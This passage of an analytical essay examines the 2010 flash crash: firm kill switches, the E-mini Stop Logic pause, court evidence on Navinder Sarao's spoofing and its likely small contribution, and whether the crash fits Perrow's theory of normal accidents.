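MacKenzie's 2021 book, *Trading at the Speed of Light*, builds on the same research but is more cautious. In a passage that Min and Borch quote, he writes that failed data checks "might" have caused a widespread shutdown of automated share trading. If they did, he considers the shutdown a fascinating example of "individually prudent, rule-bound behavior" producing collective turmoil.

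His point would largely hold even if late data mattered little. A firm that stops trading because it has lost too much money or because prices have moved too fast is also being prudent, and its bids still disappear. But the cause of the pauses matters for preventing another crash. Faster public data would help with false alarms from late feeds, but not with pauses triggered by a real fall in prices.

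### Inside a firm that shut itself down

Bo Hee Min and Christian Borch of Copenhagen Business School studied this kind of precaution through interviews. Between September 2017 and December 2020, they and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions, most of them with firms that specialise in algorithmic trading. The trading firms generally had a "kill switch" that would immediately cancel all their waiting orders.

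The researchers spent the most time with Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people that mainly trades futures at high speed on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. They interviewed 18 of its staff, some more than once, visited three times and read its internal incident reports.

In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut both transatlantic cables that connected Tyler Capital to the United States. The network company ran them far apart so that a single accident would not cut off its customers. Tyler Capital's trading was not affected, because its programs ran on a server inside the exchange's data centre, but staff in London could no longer monitor them at full speed.

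An automatic alert set off a procedure the firm had prepared. The head of trading switched to a slower monitoring tool supplied by the exchange and consulted the firm's engineers, the network company and the exchange. He decided the slower tool wasn't good enough and used the kill switch. By then almost 30 minutes had passed. The connection came back about twelve hours later, and the staff checked their systems and reconciled all orders with extra care.

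Most firms use the kill switch when they are losing too much money, but Tyler Capital used it when its programs were still working and the only fault was a delay in seeing what they were doing. Min and Borch regard this as model behaviour for what researchers call a high-reliability organisation, one that does dangerous work for years with few serious accidents, like an aircraft carrier or an air traffic control centre. Such organisations treat small faults as warnings and would rather stop too early than too late.

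Tyler Capital is not typical, and it had an interest in looking careful. It gave up its anonymity for the study, and its managers hoped to set an industry standard. The researchers checked what staff told them against internal documents and their own observations, and were convinced that the firm's commitment to being careful was real. They also thought the firm had gone further than most others.

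Even so, half an hour is far too slow a response to a flash crash. On 6 May 2010, a firm that took that long to decide would have stopped trading after most prices had recovered. Such a delay can also be too long to save the firm. In August 2012, dormant code at the US trading firm Knight Capital began to send millions of erroneous orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. A critical fault at Tyler Capital would probably have brought a faster response than the cut cables did. Min and Borch nevertheless conclude that firms may need extensive automatic controls to support their staff.

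Automatic controls react faster than people, but they also make it easier for many firms to leave the market at the same time. Programs with similar limits that monitor the same prices can all stop within a second, while people in different offices take different amounts of time to notice a problem and agree on what to do.

The central paradox in Min and Borch's study is that practices that make each firm more reliable can, in some conditions, make the market less stable. Their evidence comes from the integrity pauses and stop-loss orders of 2010. The episode at Tyler Capital doesn't demonstrate the paradox, since they report no effect on the market when the firm left. They present the paradox as a limit to what careful firms can achieve on their own, and it resembles Perrow's broader claim that safety devices can add new risks.

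One possible remedy is to oblige market makers to stay in the market when prices move against them. The old New York specialists had such a duty and had to use their own capital to keep trading going. In return, they could see waiting orders that others could not. Modern duties are weaker. In 2021, the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement required market makers in derivatives to be present for only half of a normal trading day. CME Amsterdam had the same requirement but waived it during extreme volatility, when sellers need market makers most.

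A stricter duty would force a firm that can't trust its data to keep trading without knowing the right price, and the firm might fail as a result. Firms would also want to be paid for taking that risk. Min and Borch accept that market makers must still be able to use a kill switch in some situations, but deciding which ones would be hard. An exemption for every large price move would make the rule useless in a crash.

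### Whether the exchange's pause worked

The five-second Stop Logic pause in the E-mini was also an automatic shutdown, but it halted sales and purchases together. When a firm pauses, its bids disappear while other traders keep selling. Stop Logic still let traders enter new orders, so bids could build up before anyone could sell into them. Because the E-mini trades only on the Chicago exchange, sellers couldn't take their contracts elsewhere.

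MacKenzie wrote in the London Review of Books that the pause "worked." He quotes Alison Crosthwait of the trading firm Instinet, who thought it had given people ample time to consider their positions and regain confidence. Five seconds seems short for that. MacKenzie notes that people need about 0.14 seconds to react even to a sudden sound, and deciding whether to buy during a crash takes much longer. Some traders may already have been ready to buy, and programs could easily have placed new bids in that time.

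Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin are more doubtful that the pause in E-mini trading ended the fall. In their data, the market kept falling for about 15 seconds after trading resumed and began to recover only when the late SPY reports stopped. They suggest that the pause may have helped indirectly by giving firms time to catch up with their reporting. By their account, it was perhaps necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

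The extra fall in the E-mini must have been tiny, however, because the contract reopened less than a point above its low for the day. Without the pause, the waiting stop-loss orders could have pushed it down much further. The evidence that the pause stopped the plunge in the futures is therefore fairly good. The evidence that it also caused the rise that followed is weaker, because buyers might have come back at those prices anyway.

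Until the pause at 2:45:28, SPY orders on the Nasdaq exchange responded as usual to changes in the E-mini price, within about seven or eight milliseconds. After the pause, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin found no such response until roughly 2:55. Either price messages weren't getting through, or traders had chosen to stop acting on them.

It did little for individual shares either. According to Min and Borch, halts on the New York Stock Exchange had already failed to calm the market. The same shares traded on many exchanges, so when one halted trading, sellers could still go to the others. Regulators later addressed this weakness with new circuit breakers. Many firms that normally bought shares had switched off their programs and still had to check that their data were sound. While they checked, the E-mini was already rising, but stop-loss orders in individual shares were being executed at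 a cent.

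## Whether the spoofing orders contributed

On the day of the crash, Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader working from his home in London, offered thousands of E-mini contracts that he did not want to sell. The mutual fund, the fast traders and the market makers all sent orders they were willing to have filled. If Sarao's offers helped drive buyers away, part of the crash came from deception rather than from sensible trading rules that combined badly.

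### How the layering program worked

Sarao's main tool was a program that US authorities call "dynamic layering". When he clicked a button, it placed four to six very large sell orders, each one price step above the last. The lowest was usually three or four steps above the lowest offer in the order book. The program moved all the orders about half a second after each change in the market price, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), which settled the CFTC's civil case against him.

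E-mini traders can see the ten best prices on each side of the order book, so Sarao's orders were visible to all of them. But a buyer would have had to take all the cheaper offers before reaching his.

The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) gives an example from 4 May 2010. With the best offer at 1,172.50, the program placed four orders to sell 600 contracts each, at 1,173.25, 1,173.50, 1,173.75 and 1,174.00. Over the next twelve minutes it changed the price of each order 152 times to keep the orders above the best offer. It then cancelled all four without having sold a contract.

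Sarao made his money on genuine orders. While the program was on, he typically sold contracts and bought them back slightly cheaper. After turning it off, he bought contracts and resold them as the price recovered. The court found that his genuine trades earned at least 1.7 times as much per contract when the program was on as when he had no spoof orders in the book. Between April 2010 and April 2015, the program placed 19,888 orders, and only 90 of them traded even in part.

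He also spoofed by hand. He placed orders to sell 188 or 289 contracts, normally two or three steps from the best offer, and typically cancelled them within two seconds.

### The figures for 6 May

Sarao first switched the program on at 10:20 a.m. Eastern, for about seven minutes. Its longest run lasted from 12:17 until 2:40 p.m. It began with five orders of 600 contracts each, and he added a sixth at about 2:13. The complaint and the consent order agree wherever both give a figure:

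| Measure | Figure | Complaint | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time the program was on | over 4 hours 25 minutes | yes | yes |
| Contracts offered in the long run | 3,000, then 3,600 | yes | yes |
| Value of those contracts | about $170 million to over $200 million | yes | yes |
| Share of sell orders in the book | 20 to 29% | yes | yes |
| Changes to the orders in the long run | over 19,000 | yes | yes |
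| Changes over the whole day | over 81,000 | no | yes |
| Contracts sold through the program's orders | 81 | no | yes |
| Manual spoof orders, 1:33 to 2:45 p.m. | 135, for 32,046 contracts | yes | yes |

The agreement adds little independent support, because Sarao accepted the complaint's allegations as part of a settlement, without a trial. The dollar values, however, can be checked against prices. At 1,156.50, where the lowest order started, 3,000 contracts were worth about $173 million. At the 2:40 price of 1,113, 3,600 contracts were worth about $200 million.

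Sarao sold almost nothing through the program's orders on 6 May. In his *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Gregory LaBerta (2015) reported that none of them traded, whereas the court counted 81 contracts.

The 81,000 changes were not all made before the crash. More than 60,000 of them came outside the long run, and some must have come after it. Only 4 hours and 20 minutes passed between the program's first use and the 2:40 cancellation, so Sarao must have switched it on again later that day. Neither the complaint nor the order gives the time, and neither alleges that the program was running during the plunge.

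### The government's causal chain

A sell order priced far above the market can lower the price only by changing what other traders do, because it does not use up any bids.

According to the government, Sarao's orders made it look as though far more contracts were for sale than anyone wanted to buy. Many traders and programs compare the two sides of the order book and expect the price to fall when sell orders greatly outnumber buy orders. They reacted by selling or becoming less willing to buy. In the government's account, the imbalance contributed to a sudden loss of liquidity, which, combined with other events, led to the crash.

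The government's expert, Terrence Hendershott, a finance professor at the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that the E-mini price typically fell while the layering program was on and rebounded when Sarao turned it off. Analysts working for the prosecution measured the imbalance between buy and sell orders on a sample of days in April and May 2010. LaBerta reports that it averaged about 500 contracts when the program was off, and that sell orders exceeded buy orders by about 3,000 when it was on.

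Hendershott estimated that the effect on prices was tiny. In *A Matter of Magnitudes*, the finance professor Craig Pirrong, who blogs as The Professor (2015), reported these estimates and used them to attack the case. Hendershott measured how the price moved in the five seconds after an order imbalance. For the largest excesses of sell orders, above 3,000 contracts, the effect was about 0.06 basis points (hundredths of a percent). He also estimated that a new order to sell 1,000 contracts at the fourth to seventh prices in the book had a full effect of about 0.3 basis points.

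On the second estimate, Sarao's 3,600 contracts would have lowered the E-mini's price by about 1.1 basis points, or half a price step, compared with the roughly 500 basis points it lost in the plunge.

Pirrong also objected that Hendershott gave no figures for the price changes when Sarao turned the program on and off, and that Hendershott estimated the effect of deep sell orders in general when he could have isolated Sarao's. Both objections are fair. But Pirrong misread the 361-basis-point fall during the long run as about 0.31 percent. The E-mini fell from about 1,156 to 1,113 in that time, or more than 3.6 percent. Correcting the error strengthens his argument, because it widens the gap between the estimated effect and the actual fall.

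The economist Paul Peterson (2015), in *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"*, reached a similar view from Sarao's profits. On most of the days Peterson examined, Sarao made less than one price step, or $12.50, per contract. On 4 May, for instance, he made $876,823 on 130,030 contracts, or about $6.70 each. Peterson found it hard to imagine that someone who moved the market so little could have set off the crash. But profit per contract measures only what Sarao captured, not the effect of his orders on buyers who saw them and stayed away.

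The last step in the argument, from the imbalance to the crash, has the least evidence. Hendershott ended his declaration by claiming that layering contributed to imbalances and conditions "that the regulators say led to the liquidity deterioration". The lawyer Steven Lofchie, in *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, objected that everyone who places an order contributes to the order book in this sense, and that Hendershott had merely repeated the regulators' view of what followed. The consent order has the same weakness because it supports this step by citing the regulators' preliminary findings of May 2010, which described an imbalance but did not trace it to Sarao.

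The court's figures allow a rough estimate of his share. At 2:40 p.m. his 3,600 contracts nearly equalled all the buy orders in the book. They made up at most 29 percent of the sell orders, so there must have been at least 12,400 contracts for sale. Without his, there would still have been 8,800, or about 2.4 times the number of contracts that buyers were bidding for. He made a lopsided order book worse, but most of the excess came from other people. (This assumes that the others would have placed the same orders without him. If his offers had frightened buyers away, his real share would be larger.)

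### The orders left before the plunge

Sarao cancelled the program's orders at 2:40:12, about a minute before prices began falling much faster. The Independent reported that his defence claimed he had stopped an hour earlier, but this may come from misreading 1:40 Chicago time as New York time.

Even if Sarao's program had been off for only a minute by 2:44, the timing is awkward for the government's case. By the government's own account, the price usually rebounded when he turned the program off. On 6 May, he removed 3,600 contracts, more than a fifth of the visible sell orders, and the price fell faster than before. The presence of those orders was therefore not what was pushing the price down at 2:44.

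The program could still have done harm earlier, and it overlapped with the first eight minutes of the mutual fund's sale. If the false offers had lowered the price or discouraged buyers during the previous two hours, other traders might have been closer to their loss limits, or quicker to leave, when the fund's contracts arrived. Cancelling the orders would not have reversed these effects.

His manual orders complicate the timing because they continued until about 2:45, well into the plunge. But they were brief. If each lasted two seconds, all 135 were in the book for a total of less than five of the 72 minutes over which he placed them. The court papers do not break the orders down by minute, so the number he placed after 2:41 is unknown.

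### Similar days without a crash

The CFTC alleged that Sarao used the layering program on at least 442 trading days. LaBerta's affidavit describes several of them in detail:

| Day | Total minutes the program was on | Contracts offered in a run described |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2010 | 212 | 2,700 |
| 4 May 2010 | 200 | 2,400 |
| 5 May 2010 | 254 | 2,450 |
| 6 May 2010 | over 265 | 3,600 |
| 28 January 2011 | 275 | 2,700 |
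| 22 February 2011 | 241 | 2,700 |

The program was on for longer on 28 January 2011 than on the day of the crash, and for almost as long on 5 May 2010. None of the other days had anything like a flash crash.

Sarao normally used the program for an average of seven minutes at a time and then let the price recover. On 6 May he ran it for more than two hours, which the court called "unusually long". His stack was also about a third larger than in the runs described for the other days. These differences could have made the effect larger than usual, but hardly hundreds of times larger.

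### What the full order book shows

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin tested the government's claim with records of every change to the ten visible prices on each side of the E-mini order book, and confirmed part of it. In the half hour before the crash, sell orders outnumbered buy orders by far more than was typical that spring. The excess was deep in the book, roughly where Sarao's orders stood, while the first four prices looked fairly balanced. Several days in late April and early May showed similar imbalances, which fits his activity on those days.

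They then asked whether such imbalances predict price falls. They chose 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011, two from each month, and fitted this equation:

r(t) = a + b × d(t−1) + error

Here r(t) is the percentage change in price over five seconds, and d(t−1) is the number of contracts for sale minus the number bid for in the previous five seconds, at the price levels being tested. The coefficient b measures how much the price moves for a given imbalance. The researchers counted d in units of 2,400 contracts, a typical size for Sarao's stack.

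At the fourth to seventh prices, b was −0.0135 basis points, so an extra 2,400 contracts for sale went with a fall about 1/37,000 the size of the drop on 6 May. When that day was excluded from the sample, b shrank to about −0.008 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers warn that the result including 6 May could arise even if the orders had no effect, because Sarao was active on a day when the price fell for other reasons.

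Their comparison is a little unfair to the government, because it sets a five-second effect against a fall that took minutes. Sarao's long run covered about 1,700 five-second intervals. If the effect had repeated in each, 3,000 to 3,600 contracts would have lowered the price by around 30 basis points, or less than a tenth of the fall during the run. The same calculation with Hendershott's 0.06 gives about 100 basis points, although the 0.06 reflects everyone's orders, not only Sarao's.

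Both totals are probably far too high, since they are based on the assumption that traders kept reacting for two hours to orders they had already seen. In a second test, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin followed the effect of a sudden 2,400-contract increase for about two minutes and found that it was no more than about 0.02 basis points. That is much lower than Hendershott's second estimate, but both effects are far smaller than the crash.

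### Could a small push have mattered on one day?

These tests measure an average effect, mostly on days when the market was working normally, and that average might be misleading for a crash. False sell orders, like stop-loss orders, might do real damage only when bids are scarce, and a regression over mostly ordinary days would barely show that.

That could only have happened if somebody was reacting to Sarao's orders. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin concede that trading programs may have looked for imbalances in orders away from the best prices, and that nobody can now rule out that these programs helped drive other traders out. Sarao made more money when his own program was on, which suggests that some traders did react, unless he simply chose good moments to switch it on. If a firm's program withdrew its bids whenever sell orders exceeded buy orders three to one, Sarao's orders could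 have triggered it. By the rough count above, the ratio at 2:40 was at least 3.4 with his orders and might have been as low as 2.4 without them.

This mechanism is possible, but there is no evidence that any firm used such a rule. By lowering the price, his orders could also have pushed firms closer to the limits that made them pause, though only slightly according to all the estimates.

Lofchie doubted that Sarao's spoofing could have mattered so much on one day when it had so limited an effect on some 799 others. That limited effect is good evidence that his program could not cause a crash by itself. It doesn't rule out a contribution, because the same reasoning would also clear the high-frequency traders, whose rules did little harm on other days. The exchange's records show the high-frequency traders' part directly, in their own trades, but for Sarao they show only an imbalance followed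 by a crash, and the link between the two is a guess that other traders responded.

Pirrong accepts that in such an interconnected market a small act could in theory have led to a huge change. But he thinks it is impossible to prove which act it was, because any of a vast number could have had the same effect. This undermines the prosecutors' confidence, but it also means that no one can show that Sarao's orders made no difference. Most likely, the orders contributed slightly to the conditions before the crash, but it would have happened without them.

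### Illegality, contribution and foreseeability

Doubt about what caused the crash does not help Sarao on the question of whether he broke the law. His defence stressed that traders routinely cancel orders, as many as 99 percent of them according to the evidence. In *Sarao v The Government of the United States of America*, Lord Justice Gross (2016) explained that this was beside the point, because changing one's mind about an order one was willing to have accepted is different from placing an order one never wants accepted in order to create a false picture of the market.

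Sarao's emails make his intentions fairly clear. In February 2009 he told a programmer that he wanted to "spoof" the market down when he stood to gain from a falling price. The same month he complained that other traders were filling his spoof orders and costing him money. The specific US ban on spoofing took effect only in July 2011, so the court relied on older rules against price manipulation for his conduct on 6 May 2010. Peterson points out that those rules set no minimum size, so deliberately moving the price by a fraction of a step is enough.

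The US government did not need to prove that Sarao had helped to cause the crash, because spoofing was illegal either way. It argued before the High Court that he was spoofing that day "whether or not he caused or contributed to the flash crash". In the settlement, he admitted contributing to an extreme order-book imbalance and creating artificial prices, which is narrower than admitting that he contributed to the crash. Because the admission was part of a bargain, it is also weak evidence about how the market worked.

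District Judge Purdy, the English judge who first approved Sarao's extradition, heard a competing explanation from the defence's expert, the finance professor Lawrence Harris. According to Purdy's ruling in *The Government of the United States of America v Navinder Singh Sarao* (2016), Harris mainly blamed the mutual fund's order, on a day of worry about Greece. Harris had not examined Sarao's trading data, whereas Hendershott had. Purdy found that the crash could not be blamed "wholly or mostly" on Sarao. That finding leaves open whether he was a minor cause, and an extradition court was not the place to settle the question.

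Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin argue that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have predicted it. He had used the same methods on many days and seen small price changes at most. The government never alleged that he intended a crash. Foreseeability mattered in practice because US sentencing guidelines for fraud count only financial harm that was reasonably foreseeable.

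Sarao could not reasonably have foreseen the crash itself, since the exchange, the regulators and firms with far better data did not know the market was about to collapse either. But he could foresee smaller harms, and he intended them. He meant to mislead other traders and to profit when they sold too cheaply or paid too much. He could also see on his screen that buyers were scarce on the afternoon of 6 May, and he responded by adding a sixth order, which was reckless towards the people he was trading against.

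## Whether the crash fits the definition of a system accident

Neither Sarao's deception nor the mutual fund's carelessness can explain why the price rose while the fund's program was selling fastest, or why some shares traded at a cent. The sociologist Charles Perrow attributed disasters of this kind to interactions among a system's parts rather than to a single faulty part or person. His theory, set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised 1999), grew out of a paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania.

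### Perrow's theory

In what Perrow calls a component failure accident, a part fails and the damage spreads along a foreseeable path, as when a dam bursts and floods the valley below. In a system accident, two or more failures interact in a way nobody expected and do far more harm together than they would have done separately. The failures can be small, and they may lie in the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or environment.

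Perrow also calls a system accident a "normal accident". By "normal" he means that some systems will eventually have such accidents because of their structure, even if very rarely. He compares this to dying, which is normal even though each of us does it only once.

A system is prone to these accidents when it combines complex interactions with tight coupling. Complex interactions are unplanned sequences that people cannot immediately understand. An assembly line has mostly linear interactions. A breakdown halfway along holds up the later stages, and everyone can see why. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a problem in the later stage can affect the earlier one. Perrow stresses that even there most interactions are linear, but a few complex ones can be enough to cause a system accident.

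Tight coupling means that there is so little slack between parts that one part's trouble reaches the next before anyone can intervene. A university has many complex interactions but loose coupling. If a teacher falls ill, a colleague can take the class or the students can wait. Perrow places systems on a chart with these two dimensions, from which the following examples come:

| | Mostly linear interactions | More complex interactions |
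|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, aircraft |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, trade schools | Universities, mining |

Adding safety devices may not help a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, because each device is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives an example from the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

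Four failures coincided at Three Mile Island. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow writes that operators could have handled any one of them easily. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. A valve stuck, and the control room showed only the command sent to it, not its position. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and more than half the core melted. The reactor's builder blamed the operators. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow replied that even the builder's experts at the site had found the event incomprehensible.

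Perrow's definitions suggest what to look for on 6 May: several failures that combined, a sequence of events that people neither expected nor understood at the time, too little slack to intervene, and safeguards that made things worse. His later writing adds the condition that wrongdoing should not adequately explain the accident.

### Failures, surprise and confusion

Several failures combined in the share markets: late public data, data checks that misread the delay, and stub quotes in place of real bids. Failures are harder to find in the E-mini market, where CFTC staff found no significant malfunction. The fast traders' programs did what their owners wanted. The closest thing to a faulty part was the selling program, which had no limit on how fast it could sell.

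*Large-scale Complex IT Systems* (Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues, 2011) argues that independently managed programs interacted to create conditions that none of their owners or developers had foreseen, and that software bugs did not cause the crash. This account describes the futures market well, but it leaves out the technical trouble at the New York Stock Exchange.

A crash without failures would not meet Perrow's original definition, which requires failures to interact. In the 1999 edition, however, he discusses with approval a case that Scott Snook of West Point called "a normal accident without any failures". In that case, US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters in clear weather over northern Iraq in 1994. Over three years of safe daily flights, each unit had drifted from the written procedures in small, practical ways that were harmless on their own. Dulac and colleagues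 go further and argue that accidents can result from parts that are all working as intended.

The fall in the E-mini resembles Snook's case more than Three Mile Island. The market looks worse, though, because the military units had drifted away from common procedures, whereas the trading firms had never had a common plan for selling in a thin market.

People had expected some parts of the sequence. The exchange had built Stop Logic to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders. There had also been warnings about very fast crashes in general. *The global financial markets*, a review for the UK government by Cliff and Northrop, reports that Dave Cliff had warned the government of a possible catastrophe in automated trading, in a paper whose final version he submitted nine days before the crash. The finance professor James Angel had repeatedly warned the SEC during the previous year.

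Such warnings do not rule out a system accident. Perrow's 1981 article lists signals that make sense only in retrospect as a typical feature of system accidents, and the warning before Three Mile Island was much more specific. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, had described in a memo how such an accident would unfold, and both the nuclear regulator and the reactor's builder had received the memo months earlier. The warnings about markets, as Cliff and Northrop describe them, concerned the danger of a fast crash. They did not describe a seller that would speed up in response to resales of contracts it had already sold, or firms that would shut down because of a delay in data they didn't trade on.

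The crash fits the incomprehensibility part of the definition best. Perrow requires that the people involved be unable to make sense of events for some critical period, and on 6 May that period lasted longer than the fall in prices. Many traders stopped trading because they could not tell what was happening. The regulators took nearly five months to publish their final explanation, and researchers still disagree with parts of it.

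But some of the confusion was avoidable. Sommerville and colleagues distinguish between inherent complexity, which comes from relationships that keep changing as a system runs, and epistemic complexity, which comes from not knowing enough about the system. Much of the traders' confusion on 6 May came from epistemic complexity. Somebody watching the exchange's account records live might have noticed within minutes that fast traders were passing contracts to one another. The records would have been less useful for predicting which firms were about to withdraw, since that depended on private limits and on what other firms did.

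### Slack and safeguards

Perrow lists six signs of tight coupling in *Normal Accidents*. The E-mini market showed some of them clearly and others only in part:

| Sign of tight coupling | The E-mini on 6 May |
|---|---|
| Processing cannot wait | Absent: the exchange stopped trading for five seconds without doing any damage |
| Steps must follow a fixed order | Present: orders traded by price and then by time, and a triggered stop-loss order became a sale at once |
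| There is only one way to reach the goal | Partly present: the contract traded on one exchange, but a fund could also hedge by selling SPY |
| There is little slack | Present: fast traders and market makers together held fewer than 6,000 contracts |
| Buffers exist only by design | Partly present: the exchange had designed Stop Logic, but nobody had arranged for buyers to return |
| Substitutes exist only by design | Partly present: other traders replaced some of the missing bids, though no one had a duty to |

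How tight the coupling looks depends on the timescale. Nobody could have intervened in the half-second when the price fell 51 steps. But the selling program ran for more than thirteen minutes before the exchange's pause, and someone at the fund could presumably have stopped it. Human specialists still working on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange did limit some of the turmoil there, according to research by Donald MacKenzie that Min and Borch cite.

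A market is also easier to stop than a nuclear reactor. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after operators shut the reactor down, and at Three Mile Island that heat melted part of the core. No similar process continues in a futures contract while trading is halted. When trading resumed on 6 May, buyers whom no one had arranged in advance helped the market recover. Perrow treats unplanned help of this kind as a sign of loose coupling. Date errors also caused many computer failures at the start of 2000, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow wrote afterwards that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

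Perrow's remedy for tight coupling is to loosen it, so that trouble in one part does not spread. Some links between markets did loosen on 6 May, with mixed results. Some exchanges declared "self-help", which under US rules allows an exchange to disregard the prices of another that seems to be malfunctioning. The breakdown of arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY may have spared the share markets some selling, but it also cut sellers in Chicago off from buyers elsewhere. In a power plant, breaking a link mostly keeps damage from spreading. Perrow's scheme, which he drew mainly from physical plants, does not allow for the fact that a link between markets both spreads selling pressure and gives sellers access to buyers, so cutting it can make things worse on one side.

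The behaviour of the safeguards fits his theory better. Integrity pauses, stop-loss orders and the fund's 9 percent rule were precautions that all worsened the imbalance between sellers and buyers. Stop Logic was the main exception, since it probably stopped the plunge in the futures.

Bloomfield and Wetherilt (2012) explain in *Computer trading and systemic risk* that a nuclear reactor's protection system can override everything else, so a false alarm has costs and can affect safety. Engineers therefore need to limit how often the system may shut the reactor down without cause, such as once in ten years, as well as how often it may fail when needed. Bloomfield and Wetherilt found no formal equivalent for the risk controls in financial markets. A trading firm that sets its own limits has little reason to consider how a false alarm harms everyone else, so it will probably accept more false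 alarms than would be good for the market.

### The standard Perrow set for 2008

Perrow does not count the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as system accidents, because he thinks designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes in each case. He also excludes the 2008 financial crisis. In *The meltdown was not an accident*, Perrow (2010) accepts that the financial system was complex and tightly coupled, but argues that the crisis came from people who knew how much risk they were imposing on their firms, clients and society. Complexity made their deception easier and the consequences more extensive.

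Perrow (2012) supports this in *Getting to Catastrophe* by pointing out that risk assessors inside the firms, government agencies and large investors had given warnings for years before 2008. He also notes that Goldman Sachs bet against the loans it was selling to clients. The essay defines a normal accident as one in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe", but unexpected interactions still bring the system down.

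Taken literally, that definition excludes the flash crash. Sarao was trying to deceive people, the fund's managers sold 75,000 contracts without limiting the speed, and market makers met their duty to quote prices by bidding one cent. But it would also exclude Three Mile Island, where Perrow writes that people at all levels of the company running the plant did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He still counts it as a system accident because he believes one would eventually have happened even if they had tried hard.

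A more useful version of his standard would depend on whether people knowingly created the danger and whether the system could have produced the accident without them. The crash of 6 May 2010 looks quite different from the 2008 crisis on both points. There is no evidence that anyone trading that afternoon knew the market was close to collapse. Even Sarao, who was misleading other traders, could not have foreseen the collapse, and Waddell & Reed stood to lose money from it.

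The people who shaped the market's rules may come closer to the 2008 pattern. Cliff and Northrop report that the Institute of International Finance, a bankers' association, proposed circuit breakers for US markets in a 2008 study of the mortgage crisis, and that the idea seems to have met active resistance until the 2010 crash. They see this as partly a case of "normalization of deviance", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's phrase for NASA's habit of treating each shuttle flight that survived a known fault as evidence that the fault was safe.

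If exchanges or trading firms had blocked a protection they knew the market needed, Perrow could fairly have called the crash preventable, at least for individual shares. Cliff and Northrop do not show who resisted such a protection or what those people knew, and present the argument only as plausible. The argument is also hard to reconcile with their main conclusion, that the crash was a "normal failure" of a very large system. The more the crash depended on people ignoring clear warnings, the less it resembles what Perrow means by a normal accident.

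Other scholars reject his verdict on 2008. Palmer and Maher (2010), in *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, considered the role of wrongdoing and still concluded that only a simpler, more loosely coupled financial system could prevent a repeat. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Innovating Our Way to a Meltdown* also treats 2008 as a system accident, one in which the by-products of innovations, rather than failures, interacted. Anyone who accepts either analysis should find it easy to call 6 May a system accident too, because far less of that day's damage came from people who knew what they were risking.

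### What the other frameworks add

Perrow's theory barely addresses who could have made the market safer. Sommerville and colleagues address this with the idea of a "coalition of systems", independently owned systems that work together because it suits their owners. The owners may be competitors, they keep information from one another, and they can change their programs without telling anyone. Since nobody has authority over the whole design, nobody can build reliability into it. Each firm can only try to make its own system robust against what the others might do. On 6 May many firms did this by withdrawing from the market, with the results already described.

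Min and Borch classify the crash as a normal accident. They attribute the tight coupling of trading programs to the way the programs read the same order book and react to each other's orders, often within a tiny fraction of a second. They compare this to Perrow's example of military early-warning systems, which watch an opponent who is watching them. The comparison suits fast traders who try to sell ahead of one another, but is less apt for the mutual fund, whose program reacted only to volume and was not designed to anticipate other traders.

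Perrow's main rivals, the researchers who study high-reliability organisations, believe good management can prevent most accidents even in dangerous work. Min and Borch list five habits these researchers recommend: looking for small failures, distrusting simple explanations, watching daily operations closely, preparing to recover from trouble, and letting the most expert person decide in a crisis, whatever their rank.

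Dulac and colleagues doubt that the organisations behind these recommendations were ever tightly coupled or especially complex. Air traffic controllers keep planes far apart and hand them over between separate sectors, which gives everyone time to correct mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay its flights in bad weather. Staff in both also understand nearly all the technical aspects of their work, and safety is their main purpose. None of this is true of a trading firm, which cannot see its competitors' programs and exists to make a profit. The five habits could still protect the firm itself, but the high-reliability school studies single organisations, and the trouble on 6 May arose largely from interactions between them.

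The same authors also think Perrow is too pessimistic. In their view, he treats redundancy as if it were the only way to make a system safer, when engineers can also remove hazards, simplify designs and loosen the links between parts. They add that engineers can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship could sink. Stop Logic was a similar safeguard. The exchange only had to foresee that a run of stop-loss orders might push the price down too far, not the fund's order or the late data from New York.

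Vecellio (2014), in *High Frequency Trading, Accident Investigation, and the 6 May 2010 Stock Market*, applied a method that starts from this more hopeful view. STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), developed by Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a problem of control. An investigator identifies what should have kept the system within safe limits and then looks for ways in which the control was inadequate:

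- Nobody took a necessary action.
- Somebody took an unsafe one.
- The action came too early or too late.
- The action stopped too soon or went on too long.

Vecellio modelled the E-mini market as a process with two controllers, the order book and the exchange's circuit breaker. Traders could destabilise the market by sending far more sell orders than buy orders, and the only response was a five-second pause. He objected that exchange policy set the length of the pause regardless of whether the market had stabilised, so trading might resume too soon.

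The exchange's rule was a little better than that, because Stop Logic could extend the pause if the reopening price was not close enough to the last trade. The number of bids behind that price did not affect the length of the pause, so the weakness Vecellio found was real but smaller than he thought. It did no visible harm on 6 May, since the price hardly fell any further.

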